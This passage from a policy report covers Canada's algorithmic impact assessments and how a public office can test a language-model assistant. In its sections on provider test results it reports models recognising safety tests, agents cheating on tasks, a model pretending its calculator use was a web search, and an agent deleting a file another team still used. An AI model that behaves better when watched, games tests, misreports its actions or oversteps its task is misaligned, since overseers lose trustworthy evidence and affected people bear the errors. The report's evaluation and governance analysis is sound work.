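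Readers of the published AIA would not notice either. The form shows the selected option and its points, so a "No" from a department that checked looks the same as a "No" from one that didn't know. Publishing a list of the answers a department didn't know would solve this part of the problem without raising any department's score.

### What could catch a wrong answer

Projects at Level II and above need a peer review before production. A 2020 report by professors Jason Millar and Kelly Bronson helped shape the official instructions for reviewers (University of Ottawa, *Shaping responsible AI in government*).

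According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers start by comparing the AIA answers with the available information to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new AIA, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department must also ensure that outside suppliers' documentation is available. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review, which involves much more scrutiny than Article 27 requires for a FRIA.

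Reviewers should have access to the model "where possible", and they don't necessarily have to reproduce the system's outputs. When the model runs on another firm's servers, they will probably see the same supplier documents as the department. They can still catch some errors without access to the model, such as a wrong answer about whether it is commercial. The bigger weakness is that Level I projects need no peer review. If unknown answers have wrongly put a project at Level I, no peer reviewer will have the chance to correct the level.

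Testing and monitoring are mandatory at every level. The 2023 text of the directive requires departments to develop processes for testing the data and the underlying model for unintended bias before launch, and for monitoring outcomes afterwards. It sets no minimum number of test cases and no maximum error rate. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require departments to test for accuracy too, and to record complaints and every time a human overrides the system. The benefits office needs such records to find out how often its caseworkers overturn a wrong recommendation.

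On paper, the directive's strongest provisions cover proprietary software. Under the 2023 text, the supplier must deliver all released versions of its components to the department. The government also keeps the right to test them, or to have outside auditors test them, when a specific audit, investigation or court case requires it. Article 27 gives EU deployers no comparable right.

But a department can't invoke that right just to fill in the AIA properly. It is also unclear how the delivery rule would apply to a model that stays on the provider's servers. If the model counts as a software component, the provider would have to hand over its weights, which the leading AI companies would surely refuse. If it doesn't count, the rule doesn't cover the part of the system the department knows least about.

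The 2024 proposal kept the testing right but replaced the delivery rule with a broader duty to obtain and safeguard all released versions of software components. That duty has the same problem. In its current AIA instructions, the Secretariat advises departments to ask their lawyers whether trade secrets and licences could limit testing of a proprietary system, and a department that asks before signing a contract can still negotiate.

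### The federal pay assistant

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), which handles pay for many federal employees, has a backlog of pay cases and has committed to fixing problems caused by Phoenix, the federal pay system. It built a prototype assistant for the staff who work on these cases. The assistant compares an employee's data with collective agreements and official policies, points out discrepancies and recommends what to do, and the staff member decides. The first cases were all more than a year old and involved employees who had temporarily filled a higher-paid job. PSPC wrote in one project description that the assistant works on synthetic data, while the published assessment also mentions production data (data from real cases).

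Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for the prototype gives a raw score of 54, a mitigation score of 38 and a current score of 46, which put the project at Level II. The department used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which has different maximum scores, so the 46 should not be divided by today's maximum of 169. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* describes that version as having around 80 questions and taking at least 35 minutes.

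Scores without a maximum can mislead in other cases too. The Government of Canada rated one employment insurance project Level I with a score of 30 and another Level II with a score of 27.

In PSPC's answers, the questions about data account for 31 of the 54 points, the impact assessment for 15, and the project's risk profile and policy authority for 8. The questions about the algorithm added none. PSPC answered "No" both when asked whether the algorithm would be a trade secret and when asked whether it would be difficult to interpret or explain.

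The mitigation score then qualified the project for the 15% deduction, which lowered its impact score from 54 to 46. The project was still in the design phase, and most of the mitigation questions are about what the department will do. PSPC got points for planning to test its data for bias, keep a log of changes and record overrides. These are good plans, but PSPC received the deduction before carrying them out.

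### Which model does the pay assistant use?

PSPC's assessment does not name a model or a supplier. It compares the assistant's algorithms to a recipe with steps in a fixed order, which sounds like a description of conventional software. Both "No" answers would be easy to accept if that were the whole system.

Other evidence suggests that the assistant used a language model. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Virtual Assistant* (2024), a public record about the pilot, describes "natural language conversations" with references to documents and lists "generative" among its keywords. Few departments would train their own language model for this, so the assistant most likely ran on a general-purpose model from another firm, though neither document confirms this.

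If that is right, at least one of the two answers was probably wrong. "No" on trade secrecy is hard to defend for a closed commercial model. It is reasonable for an open-weight model, but "No" on explainability is still doubtful, because nobody can read the reason for a recommendation from billions of parameters. PSPC notes that the assistant lists the steps behind each recommendation. If a language model writes that list, it is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the recommendation.

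PSPC may have been thinking only of its own software. It noted that the source code of mPersona, an earlier pay tool it had tested and dropped, was open to everyone (Public Services and Procurement Canada, 2024). But an application with public code can still rely on a secret model.

The answer about training data raises a similar doubt. PSPC stated that it had collected the data used to train the system. This can't be true of a general-purpose model, whose training data comes mostly from elsewhere. It might be true of data used for some additional training, or PSPC may have meant the policies and job aids that the assistant consults.

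Some of PSPC's other answers look odd regardless of which model it uses. It got a mitigation point for using information in a closed system with no connections to any other system, but elsewhere on the form it reported that the assistant would interface with other IT systems. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the decisions concern their pay. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but to explain the rating it described how the assistant makes work less tedious for pay staff and didn't mention the employees waiting for their money.

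The one performance figure in the form is that staff spent an average of 22% less time on each of these cases with the assistant. The form does not include a figure for how often the assistant's advice was right, and nothing in the published answers indicates that the questionnaire required one.

### The Compensation Virtual Assistant

In March 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC) published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), Compensation Virtual Assistant (CVA)*, which covers a tool the department was about to put into production. The assessment describes the CVA as a search tool. When pay staff ask a question, the CVA checks it against approved policies and generates a summary with links to the original documents.

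The Compensation Virtual Assistant looks like a successor to the prototype, although PSPC doesn't mention the earlier project in its description. The new tool seems narrower in scope, since PSPC describes it as finding and summarising rules, whereas the prototype examined an employee's data and recommended how to resolve the case. Staff can check a summary fairly easily by opening the linked document. They are less likely to notice if the tool has missed a second document with an exception, because no link would lead them to it.

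PSPC's description gives the tool's purpose but again omits the model and supplier, so readers can't look up how the model performed in anyone else's tests.

### What Canada has changed

Officials had noticed this gap before the Compensation Virtual Assistant went into production. The fourth review proposed that departments name the developer and the product and describe the model. It also proposed adding a question to the questionnaire about how badly people would be affected if the system wrongly included or overlooked them. The answer would show how serious a wrongful refusal would be, but not how many there would be.

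The questionnaire has since grown from 51 to 65 risk questions and from 34 to 41 mitigation questions. It now covers who developed and configured the system. The rule for unknown answers hasn't changed, so a department can name its supplier and still get the lowest score on everything the supplier won't tell it.

Under other proposals, a senior official would approve each AIA and send the Secretariat a summary of how the project meets the directive, and the Secretariat would publish an annual overview. An official who has to sign the form may ask harder questions about it, but signing it gives the department no new information about the model.

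The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* advises departments to read both the directive and the separate guidance on generative AI before they adopt a generative AI system. In May 2026 the government added the *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which covers systems that take actions as well as produce text. Under the guide, departments should limit what data and tools an agent can use, make sure they can stop it and undo its actions, and test it with realistic edge cases and hostile inputs.

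Much of this would help a department that can't see inside the model. The benefits office could give its assistant read-only access to the income register, so the assistant couldn't alter a claimant's record however the model behaved. The guide also recommends having experts do some of the agent's tasks by hand and comparing the results, so the office could estimate the assistant's error rate itself. But the guide also tells departments to be able to explain how the system makes decisions, and it is unclear how they could do that with a language model bought from a supplier.

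### Can departments score themselves?

Deshaies, the official in charge of helping agencies with their AIAs, told the World Privacy Forum that the assessments had improved in the first five years, but acknowledged in its *AI Governance on the Ground* that they vary in quality. Agencies don't have to work with Deshaies's team, but those that do tend to produce more robust assessments. The team's help plausibly explains this, although careful agencies may also be the most likely to ask for it.

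The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists the Secretariat as the publisher of an AIA for Knockri, a tool it wanted to pilot for evaluating job candidates. According to the Government of Canada, the pilot scored 28, which put it at Level I, so it needed no peer review. The low level is easier to defend because candidates could ask for a different selection procedure and appeal their results. Still, the EU treats the ranking of job applicants as high-risk, and the Secretariat scored its own proposed pilot with a questionnaire it had written.

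The advocacy group AIGS Canada asked for stronger evidence in its response to the fourth review, *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It called for continuous monitoring, more human oversight and mandatory safety cases for advanced AI. It wants safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation, which seems excessive for a tool that looks up pay rules but less so for one that recommends refusing benefits.

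A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the benefits office couldn't find out how its assistant treats people who write in a second language, its safety case for launching the assistant would be incomplete, whereas on the AIA the same ignorance can only keep the score down.

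## Do a provider's test results predict behaviour in a particular use?

Neither the EU's FRIA nor Canada's AIA requires a figure for how often a system is wrong. An office that wants one will find that the model provider has already published many test results. Some are benchmark scores, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Others come from safety tests, which measure, for example, how often the model writes forbidden content when testers try to provoke it. Providers publish these safety results in a system card, a report released with a new model.

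Each test result describes what one model did with one list of prompts, under one set of instructions and one scoring rule. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which averages 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. That average doesn't show whether the model will solve a particular problem, and it is even less informative about how the model will do on other mathematics tests. A smaller DeepSeek model got 90.5% on one set of "reasoning" problems and 13.3% on another.

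### From a published score to the benefits office

To treat a published score as its own success rate, the benefits office has to assume that six things match.

| What has to match | How it can fail at the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Task | The test has exam questions about law, while the assistant applies local rules to a file |
| Inputs | Test items are tidy and complete, while claims arrive with scanned letters and missing pages |
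| Language | The test is in English, while claimants write in several languages |
| Instructions | The model provider used its own prompt or none, while the software company wrote another |
| Users | The test involves no people, while the office has claimants and hurried caseworkers |
| Scoring | The test counts all errors equally, while a wrongful refusal costs a claimant more than a wrongful approval |

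Language and instructions can change a result, as the Swiss referendum questions and the tests of Claude's system prompt showed. A benchmark's task can also differ from the deployer's, even when its name sounds right. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the preprint of the same work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) examined a benchmark made from civil service exam questions. Its designers present it as a test of logical reasoning, but the questions also demand considerable ability in several other areas. A high score might especially reassure a public office, but it wouldn't show whether the model can apply housing benefit rules to a pile of letters.

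Another problem is that models can often recognise safety tests from the inputs. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the tests were recognisable because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the published result will be too favourable.

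A score can also be too high because the model cheated. The US standards institute NIST describes AI agents solving test tasks with information they wouldn't have in the real setting. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated monitor to search for cheating and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since it may miss cases.

### What happens when people use the model

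The best evidence on users comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants used either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual sources (Adlam, *LLM chatbots look smart in tests*). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

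Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The loss was much larger in naming the condition, since the models were not very good at choosing the next step even when working alone.

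University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* reports that participants often didn't know what information the model needed, that small changes in the wording of a question produced very different answers, and that the models mixed good advice with bad in ways participants struggled to separate. The researchers also read 30 of the conversations and, according to Nature Asia (2026), saw participants give incomplete or wrong information and models sometimes generate misleading information in response.

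Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, which are cheaper than recruiting people. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that neither the simulations nor the benchmark scores predicted how poorly real people would do. A simulated patient presumably describes its symptoms more fully than someone who doesn't know which ones matter. All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at getting missing details from users, but a provider would need another trial with people to show that they now do as well as the tests predict.

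Other users can get very different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, 85.3% of students with a model were correct, compared with none in the control group. The two trials used different cases and measures, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training. Still, medical students know which symptoms to mention and can recognise a plausible answer.

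The benefits office's caseworkers are probably more like the students, and its claimants more like the public in Bean's trial. The same assistant could therefore help staff but be useless or even harmful to claimants on a public website. A test of the model alone would not show this difference, because it would produce a single score for both uses.

### The same application at three levels

NIST has tried to measure this difference directly. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for the same tasks. Model testing uses a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make the application fail, and in field testing, people use it as they normally would. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were to discuss a TV series without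 spoilers, plan a meal and plan a trip.

NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application's output is invalid or unreliable.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, trip planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, TV spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
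| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because each had a different task. Comparing levels within one application is more useful. The fixed prompts made A and B look less risky than they were with ordinary users, and made C look much riskier.

Part of the difference might come from the scoring, since half of each field score consists of users' own ratings and model testing has no users. But NIST's annotators answered five of the same questions at both levels. The averages for those five are 0.72 and 2.13 for A, 2.29 and 2.88 for B, and 6.30 and 2.84 for C. The scoring therefore explains some of the gap for B but very little for C.

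The prompts probably explain more. Application C's model test consisted of eight prompts about a single Fourth of July cookout, with a vegetarian, a nut allergy, a coeliac patient and a request for food "the more raw, the better". Someone planning an ordinary dinner would give the model fewer chances to make a mistake. Scores from the fixed prompts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the benefits office couldn't correct a published score by adding a safety margin.

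Three low-stakes examples can't show how large such gaps usually are. The annotation was also difficult. In 111 of 964 risk annotations, the annotator couldn't determine whether the application had broken its rules.

### Predicting success from abilities

Zhou and colleagues argue that average test scores predict performance elsewhere poorly because they mix the difficulty of the test with the ability of the model, and that measuring the two separately makes forecasts possible.

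The method starts with 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it contains, both of which make it harder. Each scale has a written rubric for rating a task from 0 to 5 or higher. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 test items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters.

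The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the items. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, a model with an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning will probably solve a problem rated 2 on that scale, provided the problem demands little on the other scales. To forecast results, the researchers trained a small statistical model for each language model. The statistical model uses an item's ratings and a measure of how easy the answer is to guess to estimate the probability that the language model will get the item right.

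A standard measure of such forecasts, the AUROC, works like this. Take one item that the language model got right and one that it got wrong. The AUROC is the chance that the forecast gave the higher probability to the item it got right, so coin tossing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Forecasting the same average for every item also scores 0.5. Averaged across the 15 models, the 2025 preprint reports these results:

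| Items to forecast | AUROC | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

For new tasks, the best rival method, a language model trained on the text of the questions, reached 0.79. On new benchmarks, the forecasts got noticeably worse for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training items and a shortage of very hard ones, both of which could be fixed. But most of today's leading models reason this way, so the weaker figures are the relevant ones for a buyer.

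Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the method, reports about 88% accuracy in forecasting the performance of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This is close to the preprint's AUROCs for the two models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. If the figure comes from those scores, it doesn't mean that 88% of forecasts were right, and it doesn't apply to unfamiliar tasks.

The benefits office could use this method to sort claims. A claim with three part-time jobs and a separation halfway through the year is much more demanding than one with a single payslip. Even with an AUROC of 0.75, the method would help the office identify the claims the assistant is most likely to get wrong and send them to its most experienced caseworkers.

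Estimating the overall error rate is harder. An average gap of 4 percentage points is as large as the 4% error rate in the running example, so the office couldn't reliably distinguish an assistant that is wrong on 4% of claims from one that is wrong on 8%. The scales also cover only what a task demands. A claim in clumsy second-language prose might get a higher rating for the comprehension it demands, but no scale measures whether the model takes clumsy writing as a sign of a weak claim.

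### A provider that checked its own forecasts

Ability scales forecast whether a model can do a task. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a model would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with its behaviour after release.

OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model labelled these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. The share of replies with each label was the forecast for the released model. After release, OpenAI labelled the new model's real replies in the same way. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

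The study also found that one kind of system-card result is a poor predictor of real behaviour. OpenAI's system cards report tests on "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests predicted the direction of the change correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations predicted it correctly 92% of the time for the same kinds of misbehaviour, and 84% of the time across all the kinds tracked.

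Forecasts of the actual rates were rougher. They correlated strongly with the real rates (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), so the method could tell common from rare misbehaviour. Individual forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. If the benefits office had 2,800 wrongful recommendations a year, a forecast within a factor of two could be as low as 1,400 or as high as 5,600.

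For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They were closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. Safety teams most want to know about these large changes, but nobody could identify them until after release.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product. If the set-up had matched the product perfectly, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They have since fixed what they suspect was the main mismatch.

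Tool use is harder to replay, because an unreleased model shouldn't be run on live systems. For OpenAI's internal coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and past tool results. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. A similar imitation of the government income register might let the software company test a new model without accessing anyone's records.

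The published forecasts themselves are of little use to the benefits office. OpenAI left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from its business product and its API, through which software companies use its models. The benefits assistant runs through an API and reads attached letters. The list of 20 kinds of misbehaviour also doesn't include recommending refusal of a valid claim.

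The method is more promising than the numbers. When Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These older, less similar conversations were still informative, but less so than recent ones from the same product. The office's own past claims would resemble its future ones even more closely, which is a good reason for it to run its own tests.

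### Choosing between models

A buyer may not need an exact rate if it only has to choose between two products. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one test in which an agent assigned to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. In the benefits office, cheating might mean marking a claimant's income as checked without opening the register.

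OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. If two otherwise similar products run on Astra and Flash, the office should prefer the one with Astra. Flash's rate is nearly eighty times Astra's, so Astra would probably still cheat less on a different task, even if the gap shrank a lot. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs, and the difference between that and Astra's rate is much too small to base a purchase on.

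The office should not expect any of these rates in its own work, because each is an average over 25 scenarios. An average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If the office's work resembled that one scenario, 0.8% would be far too low an estimate. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the results more trustworthy, but it prevents the office from checking how closely the scenarios resemble its own work.

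Even the ranking of models on a provider's tests could change once a software company adds its own instructions. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that telling models not to cheat on a cybersecurity test reduced cheating overall but increased it in four of the 22 models.

### Which results carry over

Test results best predict a model's competence at self-contained tasks. If someone else's tests show that a model reliably reads figures from documents and compares them with a threshold, it will probably do the same with payslips, as long as the payslips are about as legible as the test documents and the rules about as complicated. For such tasks, the office can reasonably rely on published results, preferably ones that report how difficult the test items were as well as the average score.

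Test results predict tendencies such as cheating or deception less well in a particular use. A large difference between two models is useful evidence about which one to buy, and a rate measured on traffic very similar to the deployer's own may be right to within a small factor. But rates aren't stable even within one product. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also updating the instructions in that period.

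A provider's test results hardly predict rare failures, because a test may never produce them. A fault that occurs in one claim in 50,000 would affect about two people a year at the benefits office, but a tester would need to run about 150,000 representative claims for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A deployer has to test the assistant with people to measure what happens when claimants or caseworkers use it. Bean and colleagues could not have predicted from any score for the model alone that their participants would do no better than the control group. Differences between groups of claimants also have to be measured with people, unless the provider's tests included people who write as those claimants do.

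## What can a deployer learn by testing the model from outside?

The benefits office can run its own test before launch. It has an archive of past claims and caseworkers who know the rules, and it needs no more access to the model than any customer gets. With about a thousand claims, it can estimate the assistant's error rate to within roughly a percentage point. It can learn much less about failures that happen once in tens of thousands of claims, and it often won't learn why the assistant failed.

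### Setting up the test

The office starts with a random sample of recent claims, including those with crooked scans and missing pages. A sample of the claims caseworkers remember as difficult can't give an overall error rate, though they will be tempted to pick those. The office should also draw extra claims from small groups and give each one less weight in the overall figure. In the running example, a random 1,000 entitled claimants would include only about 143 who write in a second language.

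Some of the old decisions were wrong, so a test that used them as the answer key would mark the assistant correct for repeating the office's mistakes. It is better to have two experienced caseworkers decide each claim afresh, without seeing the assistant's answer, and a third settle any disagreement. If that takes an hour of staff time per claim, 1,000 claims take more than half a year of one person's work, which is probably the largest cost of the test.

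Next the office writes a pass rule, before anyone has seen a result. Otherwise people may decide afterwards that a disappointing 3% is acceptable. The rule might require 95% confidence that the assistant wrongly recommends refusal for fewer than 2% of entitled claimants. With 1,000 entitled claimants in the test, this allows at most 12 errors, because an assistant with a true error rate of 2% would make 12 or fewer less than 5% of the time. An assistant with a true rate of 1% would still fail about one time in five, and reducing that risk without loosening the rule would require a larger sample.

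The office then runs the complete product, with the software company's real instructions, the current rule documents and the register look-up switched on, since each of these can change what the model does. It also records which version of the model it tested, because the result may not hold for the next one.

The office should run each claim through the model several times. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that many requests have a small but real chance, often below 1%, of producing an answer the model normally refuses to give. A valid claim could have a similarly small chance of being refused. Repeat runs show which claims get different results from run to run, but they don't enlarge the sample. If none of the 1,000 claims involves a foreign pension, the office won't learn how the model handles foreign pensions, even if it runs each claim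 ten times.

### Changing one fact about the claimant

To find out whether the assistant treats groups differently, the office copies a claim and changes one attribute, such as the name, the sex or the dialect of the letter. It then compares the assistant's results for the two versions.

A deployer should compare the model's written reasons as well as its recommendations. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* examined models' summaries of care case notes. Llama 3's summaries showed no measurable difference between men and women, but Gemma's mentioned men's physical and mental health more often and more bluntly. For example, Gemma wrote that a man "is disabled" but that a woman "requires assistance". A caseworker who reads only the summary might take the woman's claim less seriously, even if the model recommends approval for both.

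Some attributes should change the answer. In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, human graders reviewed pairs of questions that differed in the patient's identity and judged in 91% of cases that the answers should be the same. In benefit claims, age, disability and household are often legally relevant, so someone who knows the rules has to mark, for each pair, whether a difference would be an error.

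Dialect is harder to change than a name because a rewrite can alter the facts, as seems to have happened in some of Priest's consumer complaints. The office could instead give the same fact sheet to several people who write in a second language and ask each to write the letter.

### How many claims are enough?

Suppose the office tests the model on 1,000 claims and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. For 1,000 claims the limit is 0.3%, so finding no errors in the test is still compatible with up to 300 serious errors per 100,000 claims.

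Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial turns up no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that finding no cases also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked. The rule applies to subgroups too, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but the limit is higher because subgroups are smaller. If the sample includes 143 entitled second-language writers and the assistant gets all of them right, the upper limit on its error rate for that group is 2.1%, or 210 of the 10,000 who claim each year.

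Comparing two groups takes many more claims. If the assistant wrongly refuses a share *p*₁ of one group and *p*₂ of the other, the number needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). For rates of 12% and 10%, the formula gives about 3,800 entitled claimants per group. At an hour of staff time each, the 7,600 answers would take one person more than four years. Large gaps take far fewer answers to detect. For rates of 16% and 2%, as in the running example, fewer than 100 per group would be enough.

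Matched pairs can greatly reduce the number needed. With two separate groups, much of the variation comes from the claims themselves, since one group may have more claims with missing pages or complicated households. Both versions in a pair have the same facts, so this variation cancels out. Only pairs that receive different recommendations provide information about the gap. If *d* is the share of such pairs and *g* is the gap, the number of pairs needed is roughly 7.84 × *d*/*g*².

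| Share of pairs with different recommendations | Pairs needed to detect a gap of 2 percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3% | About 590 |
| 6% | About 1,180 |
| 19.6% (the two versions are no more alike than unrelated claims) | About 3,800 |

The first two rows are realistic because they use rates close to the lowest and highest at which Priest's reworded complaints received different monetary decisions. Staff also need to work out the right answer only once per pair.

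But a paired test measures only the effect of the attribute that changed. If second-language writers also leave more boxes empty, and the assistant refuses incomplete forms, a paired test will miss those refusals because both versions have the same empty boxes. To find them, the office also needs to test ordinary claims from that group. It should also expect some false alarms, because testing at the 5% level will flag, on average, one in twenty attributes that make no difference.

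### Testing the caseworkers

Everything so far concerns the assistant's output. To find out what staff do with it, the office can give caseworkers claims with recommendations attached, including some it knows are wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they overturn.

If the caseworkers overturn 90 out of 100 wrongful refusals, their true overturn rate is probably between 83% and 94%. With 2,800 wrongful recommendations a year, the office would then wrongly refuse between about 170 and 480 people. That range is wide, but much narrower than the 280 to 2,520 the office had to consider when it knew nothing about its caseworkers.

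The test should contain about the same share of wrong recommendations as real use. If every second recommendation is wrong, caseworkers will quickly stop trusting the assistant, and they will look more careful in the test than they would be with a backlog. If 4% of recommendations are wrong in real use, the test needs about 2,500 files to include 100 wrong ones. Another group of caseworkers should decide the same claims without the assistant, to show how often people make mistakes on their own.

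Evidence from similar offices is limited. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate, but the benefits office mostly needs to know what happens when they are inaccurate.

### Running silently beside existing practice

In the last step before launch, the assistant processes real claims as they arrive, but caseworkers decide as they always have, without seeing its recommendations. Hospitals call this a silent trial.

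*The silent trial* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts a kidney obstruction in infants from medical images. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, on new patients. The researchers traced the fall partly to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was affected and in the image format. After corrections, the model scored 0.85–0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients. A benefits assistant is a very different product, but a redesigned claim form could plausibly make its performance worse, just as the new image format helped lower the imaging model's.

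*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI in use, reports that silent trials vary widely in method and lack formal guidance.

At 100,000 claims a year, the office would collect about 1,900 a week, about 190 of them from entitled second-language writers. It would need 20 weeks to collect the 3,800 claims from this group needed to tell 12% from 10%, but less than a week to notice a gap as large as 16% against 2%. The office can first compare the assistant's decisions with the caseworkers'. Reviewers should look at every disagreement and a sample of the agreements, because the assistant and the caseworker can both refuse the same entitled person.

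The model provider couldn't run most of these tests well, even with full access to its own model. The provider has no benefit claims with checked answers, doesn't employ the caseworkers, and can't easily recruit the people who write to this office. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) similarly observes that, for AI in general, outsiders often see behaviour that controlled tests don't produce.

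### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test of 1,000 claims will probably miss a failure that occurs in one claim in 10,000. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to forecast such failures from near misses. The benefits office can apply their method as follows.

1. For each test claim, estimate *p*, the chance that the assistant wrongly refuses it in a single run.
2. Convert *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms. A higher score means a riskier claim.
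3. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of claims that score above ψ. Fit a straight line, log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, to the ten highest scores.
4. Extend the line. The score that one claim in *n* exceeds is *Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*, which converts back to a probability of exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel.

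Suppose the office tests the model on claims from 1,000 entitled claimants and fits a line with *a* = −5.355 and *b* = −12.78. On this line, one claim in 1,000 has at least a 5% chance of wrongful refusal. For a year's 70,000 entitled claimants, *Q* is −0.30, which means the riskiest valid claim would have about a 26% chance of refusal, even if no claim in the test came close to that. On the same line, about 17 entitled claimants a year would face a chance of at least 10%.

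Jones and colleagues mostly tested whether requests for dangerous chemical and biological information would eventually succeed. When they used 900 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their sample sizes, forecasts for the riskiest request were that close 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. An error of a factor of ten matters to the office, because its 26% could really be 3% or close to certainty.

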